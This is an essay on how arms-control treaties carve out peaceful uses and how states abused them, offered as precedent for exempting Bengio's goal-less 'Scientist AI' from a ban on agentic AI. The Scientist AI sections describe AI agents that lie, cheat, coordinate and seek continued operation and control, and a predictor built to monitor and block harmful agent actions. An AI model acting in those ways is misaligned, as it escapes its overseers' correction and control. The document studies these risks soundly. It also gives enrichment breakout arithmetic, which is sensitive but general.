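# Peaceful-use exemptions in arms control as precedents for an exception for scientific AI

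## How treaties permit what they otherwise forbid, and the proposed exception for scientific AI

A treaty that forbids a dangerous technology usually permits some uses of it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets them build power reactors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban whole classes of weapons but allow vaccine research and the making of medicines. Treaties outside arms control contain similar provisions. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer but allowed their use in asthma inhalers, and the whaling convention of 1946 lets governments authorize the killing of whales for research. Such a provision, a permitted-purpose clause, allows an activity or material for stated purposes when the treaty otherwise forbids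 or limits it.

These clauses are now relevant to artificial intelligence. Some researchers want an international agreement to restrict agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues goals by planning and acting with little human direction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. An agreement could restrict agentic AI but exempt Scientist AI. Whether that exemption would work depends partly on the technology and partly on how treaties operate, and there are eighty years of experience with treaties to draw on.

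### Why bans carry permissions

The plainest reason for peaceful-use exemptions is that the technology is worth having. Nuclear, chemical and biological technologies are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, materials and often equipment serve both permitted and forbidden ends. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Nobody proposes giving up the first two to prevent the third. The preamble of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, goes further and presents permitted chemical activity as a means to the economic and technological development of all parties.

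The other reason is bargaining. Under the NPT, five states kept their nuclear weapons and the rest agreed to do without them. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes access to nuclear power as compensation for that inequality, and offers the bargain as a precedent for an AI treaty. On this view, the permission is part of what states receive for accepting the ban, and a state that loses it may feel entitled to abandon its side of the bargain.

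Permissions are harder to police for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that dual use alone does not defeat arms control. Much depends on distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into armed forces and the civilian economy. Where a weapon and its civilian counterpart look alike, states need more intrusive monitoring to catch violations. For example, an outsider can tell a warship from a ferry at a distance but has to get inside a fermentation plant to learn what it makes.

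### How drafters write a permission

Drafters have four main tools. They can permit by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Balci and Drobysz, in *Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Law*, list its peaceful uses as industrial, agricultural, research, medical and pharmaceutical. The general purpose criterion, as lawyers call this rule, bans or allows a chemical or biological agent according to what its owner intends to do with it, as judged by the agent's type and quantity. The rule covers substances that nobody has invented yet, but it is hard to check because intentions can't be observed until someone acts on them.

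A list is easier to apply. The Chemical Weapons Convention also sorts chemicals of particular concern into three schedules, and the rules for a plant depend on which schedule its product is in. But lists go out of date, and a chemist who knows the list can look for a molecule that is not on it.

Drafters can also permit a limited quantity of what a treaty otherwise forbids. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no party may hold more than one tonne in total, for any stated purpose, of the chemicals in Schedule 1, which include sarin and mustard gas.

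The remaining tool is prior approval. After the Montreal Protocol's cut-off date, a government that wanted to keep making ozone-destroying propellant for inhalers had to request a specific amount, and the parties decided together whether to grant it.

Someone must also decide who qualifies for an exemption, either the state itself or an outside body. The whaling convention lets each government issue research permits to its own nationals and set the number of whales they may kill. A clause under which each state judges its own activity is called a self-judging clause. The NPT instead relies on an outside body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States without nuclear weapons must accept its safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Balci and Drobysz note that IAEA inspectors are immune from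 arrest while they do their work.

### How a permission fails

Scope drift is the open growth of what counts as permitted, either in volume or through a looser reading of the treaty's words. Japan enlarged its scientific whaling in the Antarctic over the years without any change to the convention, and published its plans as it did so. Since nothing was hidden, the dispute was over whether the catch still counted as science.

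Cover means using a permitted activity to hide or supply a forbidden one. The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The wording of the exemption hardly mattered in this case, because the government was lying about what it did.

Breakout is a quick move from a lawful capability to a forbidden one, often after leaving the treaty. A state can follow every rule until the day it gives notice, and by then it has the trained staff and facilities. Under the NPT, a departing state must give three months' notice and explain the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea, which had already deceived inspectors, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier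 AI*), but this did not prevent the test.

Drift, cover and breakout need different remedies. A numerical cap or an expiry date works against drift but does little against a government prepared to lie. Inspectors can expose cover, but they have no power over a state that expels them. The useful measures against breakout are limits on capability, such as how much material a state may hold and how close to weapons-grade it may be, together with withdrawal terms that give the other parties time to respond.

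Five questions cover most of what matters in any permitted-purpose clause: who decides whether an activity qualifies, whether there is a numerical limit, whether the permission expires unless someone renews it, who can inspect the activity, and how states used the permission in practice.

The three major weapons treaties differ sharply in who verifies compliance. According to Balci and Drobysz, the Chemical Weapons Convention set up its own organisation to verify that activities with toxic chemicals stay lawful, the NPT gave the job to the existing IAEA, and the Biological Weapons Convention created no verifying body at all. The texts differ in length accordingly, with 165 pages for the chemical convention and its annexes, against 15 articles for the biological one and 11 for the NPT. Evidence of what states did is incomplete, because successfully using peaceful work as cover leaves no record,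 and the known cases are those that somebody discovered or confessed to.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has CAN$300 million in funding from the governments of Canada and Germany, and that Bengio has called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms.

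The case for treating agents differently starts with how companies train them. Developers first train a model to imitate text written by people, who have goals of their own. They then train it by trial and error, rewarding it for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), argues that a system trained this way behaves as if it were choosing actions for their effects, and that staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal. If so, the bad behaviour follows from the training method and should get worse as models improve.

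LawZero divides agency into three parts, which *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), calls affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the means to act. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome in the world over another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing. A classifier fitted only to match its data does not, but it acquires a preference if its designers give one class double weight. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning from what one knows. LawZero plans to build a system with high intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

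LawZero's researchers have become a little more careful about how much removing one of the three parts would reduce risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025), which set out the proposal, claimed that a dangerous system needs all three, so eliminating any one would suffice to mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that removing one reduces the risk substantially. Both papers treat each part as a matter of degree, which is awkward for a treaty because an exemption for "non-agentic" AI would need someone to choose a threshold and defend it.

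The 2025 design combines a world model, which generates causal theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by weighing those theories against one another. The inference machine returns a probability when asked, for example, whether a drug will treat a disease, and it carries nothing over from one question to the next. Bengio and colleagues foresaw three uses: helping human scientists, checking the actions AI agents propose and blocking harmful ones, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely.

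*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) turned the idea into a formal safety argument. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and a context x and outputs Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true. The target for that estimate is the Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by correctly updating a prior belief on a fixed body of data. Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from having goals. Contextualization rewrites the data so that "X is true" and "someone claimed X" are separate kinds of statement, so the Predictor learns to explain human writing instead of imitating it. Consequence-invariance means that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world after it gives an answer.

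Separate code around the Predictor, called scaffolding, carries out the system's actions, such as running a search or releasing an answer. Before releasing an answer, the scaffolding uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the release is to cause harm, and it withholds the answer if the estimate exceeds a set threshold.

The central theorem bounds the chance that training ends in a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set level even with this check in place. Simplified, it reads:

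probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that score about equally well on the training objective, before training has favoured any of them. C is the factor by which training could increase that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a hundred, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in ten million. R may be small because serious harm would take many false answers coordinated across many questions, which is rare among random systems. C may be small because nothing in the training rewards harm directly. Both arguments are plausible, but the safety of a real system depends on the actual values of R and C, which nobody has measured.

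Bengio and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or the safety of agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor. They specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. Scientist AI is a research programme with a design and a conditional proof, so an exemption written today would cover something that LawZero has not finished.

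### Who has proposed the exception

The reasons for exempting scientific AI resemble those for the older exemptions. If agency is the source of the danger, a ban on agents need not cover systems without it. The benefits are also large, and Finke observes that broad restrictions would forgo them, which is why most proposals to limit AI envisage an eventual end to the agreement. An exemption would provide benefits while the ban is still in force. It could also aid protection, since a predictor that screens the actions of AI agents would serve the purpose of the ban, much as research on vaccines and gas masks serves the purposes of the weapons conventions.

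The closest thing to a direct proposal predates the Scientist AI papers. In *AI Scientists*, a May 2023 blog post, Bengio suggested banning powerful autonomous systems that can act in the world (the "executives" and "experimentalists", as opposed to "pure scientists") unless someone proves them safe. Bengio cited international agreements on nuclear power and human cloning as examples to learn from. The headline of the AI Safety Newsletter's *Examples of AI safety progress* fairly described this as a proposal to ban AI agents, but the exception is in the same sentence as the ban.

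The boundary of the exempt category moved between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 Bengio reserved the name "AI Scientist" for a network that only generates theories. He called a second network, which answered questions, the "AI Agent", because people can use its answers to act. By 2025 Scientist AI included the question-answering machine. The change was reasonable, since a system that answers questions is far more useful. But an exemption based on the 2023 definition would have excluded the main component of the 2025 design, and the definition changed before any government had an interest in broadening it.

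The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a similar proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would close the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. Systems that combine only two of these properties would remain legal under careful management, and the chapter *Engineering the future* expressly includes "oracles" that are general and capable but passive. Scientist AI seems to fit that description.

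LawZero's researchers do not ask for an unconditional exemption for Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues write that access to it will need restriction and regulation, and Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that a user could turn it into an agent with external scaffolding. In his most recent public request, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026), Bengio instead asked for the licensing of frontier AI, with developers required to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. That would mean prior approval by an outside body, and the speech contains no exemption for Scientist AI or any other design.

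The exception in treaty form is therefore partly an inference. The idea comes from the 2023 post, the later papers describe what would be exempted, and the draft agreements to halt advanced AI provide the legal setting. One of these drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), leaves some application-specific research unrestricted.

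No treaty restricting agentic AI is in force. Even on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum in September 2026 were still calling for negotiations to begin (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin*, 2026).

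## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: a right to civilian nuclear technology

Permission for civilian use of nuclear technology came before the ban on spreading nuclear weapons. On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The speech, known as Atoms for Peace, ended a period in which the United States had tried to keep nearly all nuclear knowledge secret. American and other suppliers then published reactor science, trained foreign engineers and exported research reactors. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote nuclear technology and check that states did not use the agency's help for military ends.

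When governments negotiated the NPT in the 1960s, many of the countries they hoped to bind already had civilian nuclear programmes or expected to get them. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), offers all parties the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, including any by-products of the nuclear powers' work on explosives. Under the 1968 treaty, the states that renounced nuclear weapons kept their civilian programmes and received a promise of help, while the nuclear powers undertook to negotiate towards disarmament. Only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear powers under the treaty. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the civilian right has no expiry date.

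### The wording of the right

Article IV begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. This wording assumes that states already have the right, rather than granting it, and shields it from the rest of the treaty. A government that wants to build a nuclear plant therefore needs nobody's approval under the NPT, and anyone who objects has to show that something is wrong.

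The right covers "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination". The treaty does not define peaceful purposes, list permitted facilities or specify quantities, so the permission depends almost entirely on the purpose of the activity.

Parties must exercise their Article IV right "in conformity with Articles I and II", which forbid the nuclear powers to pass on nuclear weapons and the other parties to make or acquire them. The condition does not mention Article III, which covers safeguards. Read literally, it allows a state that breaks its inspection agreement without making a weapon to keep its Article IV right. The parties' 1995 statement of principles added Article III to the condition, but that statement did not amend the treaty.

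The second paragraph of Article IV goes further than most permissions. Parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help must do so, with particular regard for developing countries. States have long disagreed about how much this obliges anyone to sell, and *Non-proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) sets out their positions. The United States holds that Article IV gives no unconditional right to receive technology and that the supplier may first judge whether a sale fits the treaty's aims. France has argued that the right of access covers only non-sensitive items. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, stresses the words "fullest possible exchange" and objects to export controls. China has sponsored three General Assembly resolutions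 on the subject since 2021, although it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the informal group of exporters whose controls are at issue.

### How Article III ties the right to inspection

Article III requires safeguards on all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on the territory or under the control of a party without nuclear weapons. Exporters may not supply such a state with nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, unless safeguards will apply to the material. The article also requires inspectors to avoid hampering economic development or the nuclear trade.

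In practice, safeguards consist mostly of accounting for nuclear material. The state divides its facilities into accounting areas and records how much material enters, leaves and remains in each. Inspectors take their own measurements, compare them with the records and report how much material they cannot account for, with the margin of error. They aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one weapon, early enough for other governments to react.

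Inspectors cannot determine what a government intends, so Article III has them check whether any uranium or plutonium is missing, which they can often establish. This is a large improvement on a test of purpose alone. But a state can pass this check while stockpiling material for which it has no convincing civilian need, and its safeguards agreement lapses if it leaves the NPT.

### Whether the right includes enrichment and reprocessing

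Two civilian activities bring a state close to a weapon. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a bomb. The NPT does not mention either activity by name.

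On the broad reading, both count as "production" of nuclear energy, and a state may do them at any scale and level so long as its purpose is peaceful and its material is under safeguards. Article III supports this reading because its export rule expressly anticipates sales to states without nuclear weapons of equipment for producing "special fissionable material", which includes enriched uranium and plutonium. William Foster, who led the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that safeguarded enrichment in a peaceful programme would not violate Article II. Iran relies on this reading today. Its diplomat Kazem Gharibabadi, quoted in Dawn, argues that the legal test is whether material has been diverted, whatever the enrichment percentage. Press TV's *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy to the IAEA also invoked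 the "inalienable right" when rejecting an American call for Iran to give up its programme.

The narrow reading starts from the right's purpose. A country can have nuclear electricity without enriching uranium, since it can buy fuel, as most countries with reactors do. An enrichment plant with no plausible civilian customer is therefore some evidence of a purpose that Article II forbids, and the right does not apply to work done for such a purpose. In the proceedings of a 2025 workshop organised with the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, Sogol Edriss Abadi calls the right to enrich "controversial" and suggests that Iran's highly enriched uranium, which no other non-nuclear-weapon party has produced, raises questions under Article II.

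The broad reading fits the text better for plants that a state builds itself. The narrow reading is stronger on transfers, because Article IV provides for exchange but does not oblige any particular company or government to sell a centrifuge. Suppliers have used that leverage to obtain concessions. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, for example, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in return for nuclear cooperation. The treaty's wording has not changed, and any narrowing of the right has come mainly through separate agreements like this one.

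The NPT's lack of a numerical limit on enrichment caused a small diplomatic row in December 2026. The United States and Iran had been at war since February. A memorandum between them in June had left enrichment still to be discussed, according to a United Nations briefing, and the United States was resisting any deal that allowed it. On 5 December António Guterres, the outgoing UN Secretary-General, told the Doha Forum that the NPT gave countries a right to enrich up to "three point something percent", according to *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), an Al Jazeera article carried by the Dominican Republic Post. The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*, which relies on The Guardian, reports that he said 3.75%.

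Many took the remark as support for Iran, but Iran rejected it. Its mission in Vienna replied that the treaty sets no limit on peaceful enrichment, and gave as examples enrichment to 20% for making radioisotopes and to higher levels for naval propulsion. It added that no other binding instrument sets a 3% ceiling either, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). By 7 December, Iran was arguing that it was not for the Secretary-General to recognise the right or set the level of enrichment it covers, as ABC Color's *Irán responde a Guterres que no le corresponde reconocer su derecho* (2026) reports.

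Iran is correct about the treaty. Guterres was probably thinking of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted a 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. Iran's point about other binding instruments is weaker. Abadi recounts that Britain, France and Germany moved in August 2025 to restore the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. The older Security Council resolutions behind those sanctions ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment. If the restoration was valid, which Russia and China deny, Iran may not enrich uranium at all.

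The 2015 cap on Iran's enrichment also shows what setting a numerical limit on this right requires. An amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board, so negotiators worked outside the treaty. They agreed on a 15-year limit for one country, in a document that was not legally binding. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran later dropped the limits and enriched to 60%.

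### What the enrichment arithmetic does to a purpose test

The distance between 4% fuel and 90% weapons uranium looks large, and it is much smaller than it looks. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Suppose a plant splits F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 shares of f, p and w. The effort is

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

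V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either isotope. Making one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) and about 193 units of work, if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. The table gives figures for several stages of enrichment along the way. Its last column is for a small plant, with a capacity of 5,000 units a year, making one weapon's worth of material (25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's planning figure). It excludes the time needed to rearrange the machines.

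| Starting material | Kilograms needed per kilogram at 90% | Share of the work already done | Time left for the small plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 218 | 0% | 13 months |
| 3.67% (the 2015 cap) | 27 | 64% | 4½ months |
| 4% (power-reactor fuel) | 24 | 66% | 4⅓ months |
| 20% (research-reactor fuel) | 4.6 | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 1.5 | 98% | 9 days |

About two thirds of the enrichment work is therefore done by the time the uranium reaches 4%, and nine tenths by 20%. Three quarters is also a common figure for 4%, and it is correct (74%, more exactly) if the later stage strips its waste only down to the natural level and the plant reuses that waste as feed.

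Counting atoms explains the result. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. At 4% enrichment it is one in 25, so the plant has removed about 115 other uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Reaching 20% means removing 20 more, and going from 20% to 90% means removing only about four.

This is a problem for a right that depends on purpose, because a state can do most of the work of making bomb material for a declared civilian reason, under inspection, and without breaking any rule. The enrichment process is physically the same if the purpose later becomes military. Medical isotopes and research reactors are legitimate civilian purposes that can justify enriching uranium to 20%, and at that level the state in the example above is five weeks from bomb material. The problem is worse at larger scale. A large power reactor uses some 20 tonnes of 4% fuel a year, and a plant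 big enough to supply it could instead turn natural uranium into about 20 weapons' worth of 90% uranium annually.

Limits on quantity do help. The 2015 deal capped Iran's enrichment level at 3.67% and its stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, when one weapon would have needed roughly 740 kilograms at that level. A state with enough enriched uranium must still turn it into metal and build a working device, and inspectors at a declared plant would probably notice the final enrichment step. How much time they have to raise the alarm depends on how much material the state was allowed to accumulate beforehand. An exemption for AI that only predicts raises the same kind of question about how much of the work of building an agent is already done once the permitted system exists.

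### Peaceful nuclear explosions: a permission that closed

Article II bans "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", and the drafters included the second category to cover explosives meant for peaceful use. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas from rock. The United States carried out 27 such tests under a programme called Plowshare, and the Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred. Because these explosives could also be used as weapons, the drafters banned the device itself, whatever its purpose, for everyone but the five nuclear powers.

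Article V compensated the countries that gave up nuclear explosives. The nuclear powers were to make the benefits of peaceful explosions available to them under international observation, charging as little as possible for the devices and nothing for the research behind them. A country could have a canal dug, for example, without ever controlling the explosive. This is an unusual and clever way to write a permission, because it gives countries the benefit of a technology without possession of it.

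India had refused to join the NPT, so neither Article II nor Article V bound it. Its nuclear cooperation agreements with Canada and the United States allowed only peaceful uses, but did not specify whether these could include an explosion. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use and that ran on American heavy water. India maintained that it had complied with its agreements. Canada, which had warned India beforehand that it did not regard any nuclear explosion as peaceful, cut off nuclear cooperation. The main nuclear exporters began the meetings that produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

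After 1974 few governments were willing to accept that outsiders could verify whether a nuclear explosion was peaceful. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. A review conference could reconsider peaceful explosions, but only by consensus, and permitting them would then require an amendment. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, but the NPT parties agreed in 2000 to interpret Article V in light of it. No state ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V.

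Good law was only part of the reason the permission for peaceful nuclear explosions could be closed. The explosions also failed commercially, because gas from the American test wells was radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. A permission is easier to close when few people still want to use it, and that has never been true of enrichment, which supplies a working industry.

### Naval propulsion: a gap that stays open

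Nuclear reactors also power submarines, a military but non-explosive use. The NPT bans nuclear explosive devices and requires safeguards on peaceful activities, so neither rule covers a submarine reactor. Mayhew (2023) concludes in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* that the treaty permits naval propulsion with fuel of any enrichment level, whether produced domestically or imported.

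Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for its safeguards agreements with NPT parties, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards while it uses the material in a military activity that the treaty does not forbid. The state must declare that it will not make weapons from the material in the meantime, and it must keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency must agree to the timing, procedures and reporting, but it may not ask to approve the military activity or to see classified information about it.

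That weakness was deliberate. According to Mayhew's account of the negotiations, the IAEA's Director General proposed requiring approval from the agency's Board of Governors for each arrangement. The negotiating states objected that, since the NPT did not prohibit the use, no country should be able to block it. They also wanted the agency to agree "as promptly as possible". In effect, the state decides whether its activity qualifies, and the IAEA handles only the administrative details.

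No state had made a paragraph 14 arrangement by 2023, but two are now negotiating terms for naval fuel. Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States, whose own submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Australia told the IAEA's board on 11 June that its consultations with the agency "remain ongoing" (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). The AUKUS partners maintain that the NPT does not prohibit transfers of nuclear material "at any enrichment level" (UK government, *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners*, 2025). They have also accepted more scrutiny than the drafters required. Once Australia and the IAEA's staff agree on terms, the text will go to the board for "appropriate action", according to another statement from the Australian mission.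 Australia has also undertaken not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, a commitment noted by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11*, 2026).

Brazil is building its own submarine, reactor and fuel. The IAEA's *Rapport du Directeur général* (2024) records that Brazil notified the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to open talks. The two have consulted regularly since 2022. Brazil's safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, differs slightly from the standard text. According to a Brazilian working paper for the United Nations, Article 13 provides for "special procedures" while the material is in a submarine, instead of simply suspending safeguards. Brazil told the 2026 NPT review conference that the fuel would be low-enriched and that the procedures should still let the IAEA confirm that nobody had diverted it.

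Australia would hold weapons-grade fuel but no plant to make or process it, while Brazil has enrichment plants but intends to use fuel well below weapons grade. The worst case would be a state with both weapons-grade fuel and the plants to make it. Such a state could make highly enriched uranium, assign it to a submarine and keep it away from inspectors for years without leaving the NPT.

Mayhew expects later arrangements to be measured against the first, and other states may soon want one. InDepthNews reports that President Trump announced in October 2025 that South Korea would build nuclear submarines at a shipyard in Philadelphia. Iran had already cited naval propulsion in its reply to Guterres as a reason to enrich uranium above 20%. It listed naval propulsion among "peaceful purposes", although the safeguards document classes it as a non-peaceful activity.

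## Weapons programmes that grew inside civilian nuclear programmes

A government that wants a bomb can leave its declared uranium and plutonium alone and secretly make more elsewhere, or it can follow the rules until it has most of what it needs and then stop cooperating. Iraq, North Korea and Iran, unlike India, had promised not to build nuclear weapons when they joined the NPT.

### Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. It declared Soviet and French research reactors, their fuel and some laboratories at Tuwaitha, a research centre south-east of Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year and found no declared material missing.

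In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, the larger of the French reactors, before it had started up. Iraq then secretly turned to enriching uranium. Its main method, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later published, uses a magnet to bend a beam of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 ions bend more sharply and land in a separate collector. Iraqi engineers developed the machines at Tuwaitha itself and began installing them at Tarmiya, an undeclared site north of Baghdad. They also separated a few grams of plutonium from uranium secretly irradiated in an inspected reactor.

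Inspectors missed this because routine inspections covered only the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material, a handful of buildings at a site with dozens. The safeguards agreement also allowed "special inspections" elsewhere, but the agency had never used that power to look for a hidden plant. American intelligence analysts also missed the programme because they were watching the civilian route and Iraq had taken another. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, cites a 1983 report in which the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme and judged that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend on a foreign supplier providing a reactor.

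The programme was exposed only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 war, when the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site. Iraq admitted the programme in July. Miller estimates that Iraq was then a few years from a rudimentary weapon, and notes that the war was not primarily about nuclear weapons.

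Iraq also planned to use declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it prepared to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and build a single bomb within months, between IAEA inspections. Inspectors found the fuel in place in November 1990, and allied bombing ended the work early in 1991. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected.

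The civilian status of Iraq's nuclear programme gave the country a reason to employ nuclear physicists, foreign-built laboratories to train them in, and a lawful stock of highly enriched uranium. It contributed less to the enrichment machines, which Iraq built in secret, largely with industrial equipment bought abroad.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors, but it did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. By then it had a reactor at Yongbyon well suited to making plutonium, and a plant to separate the plutonium from used fuel. According to Miller, the United States had spotted the reactor under construction in 1982 but took two more years to realise what kind it was. In 1992 North Korea declared both facilities civilian, calling the separation plant a "radiochemical laboratory". It said it had separated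 plutonium only once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams.

Inspectors could check this story against the plutonium itself. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so it starts to build up again from zero each time somebody separates plutonium. After t years, the share of the plutonium-241 that has turned into americium is

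share = 1 − 2^(−t/14.3)

or about 5% after one year, 9% after two and 13% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, every sample should have given the same age. The samples instead pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also failed to match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation, so North Korea had left something out of its declaration. The IAEA's analysis, as Miller reports it, was that the country had probably already produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

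American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold reprocessing waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of them. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT, but it suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in exchange for two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. An international consortium started building one of the reactors in 2002 and stopped the following year.

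By then the agreement had collapsed, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002. In January 2003 it left the treaty on one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It then reprocessed about 8,000 fuel rods that had been under IAEA monitoring since 1994, and carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

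Safeguards caught North Korea's false declaration within months, unlike in Iraq, because North Korea had given inspectors plutonium to examine. They also kept the 8,000 rods out of use for eight years. But the agency could not force its way into the waste sites or stay after North Korea told it to leave. In June 2025 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, was still relying on remote monitoring when he reported that the Yongbyon reactor was probably running, that reprocessing had probably resumed, and that North Korea was constructing a building similar to an enrichment site at Kangson (UN News, 2025).

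North Korea's claim that its nuclear programme was civilian was weak. It hid its reactors while building them, which almost no country with a real electricity programme does, and Miller notes that satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to them. Peaceful nuclear energy mattered more as something North Korea could bargain for, first with the Soviet Union and then with the United States.

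### The Additional Protocol

Iraq had shown that inspectors could account for all the declared material in a country and still miss a weapons programme. The IAEA's board responded in 1992 by changing Code 3.1, the rule on when a state must report a new facility. The old rule required design information "normally not later than 180 days" before nuclear material arrived, by which time a plant could be nearly finished. The revised rule requires this information as soon as the government decides to build.

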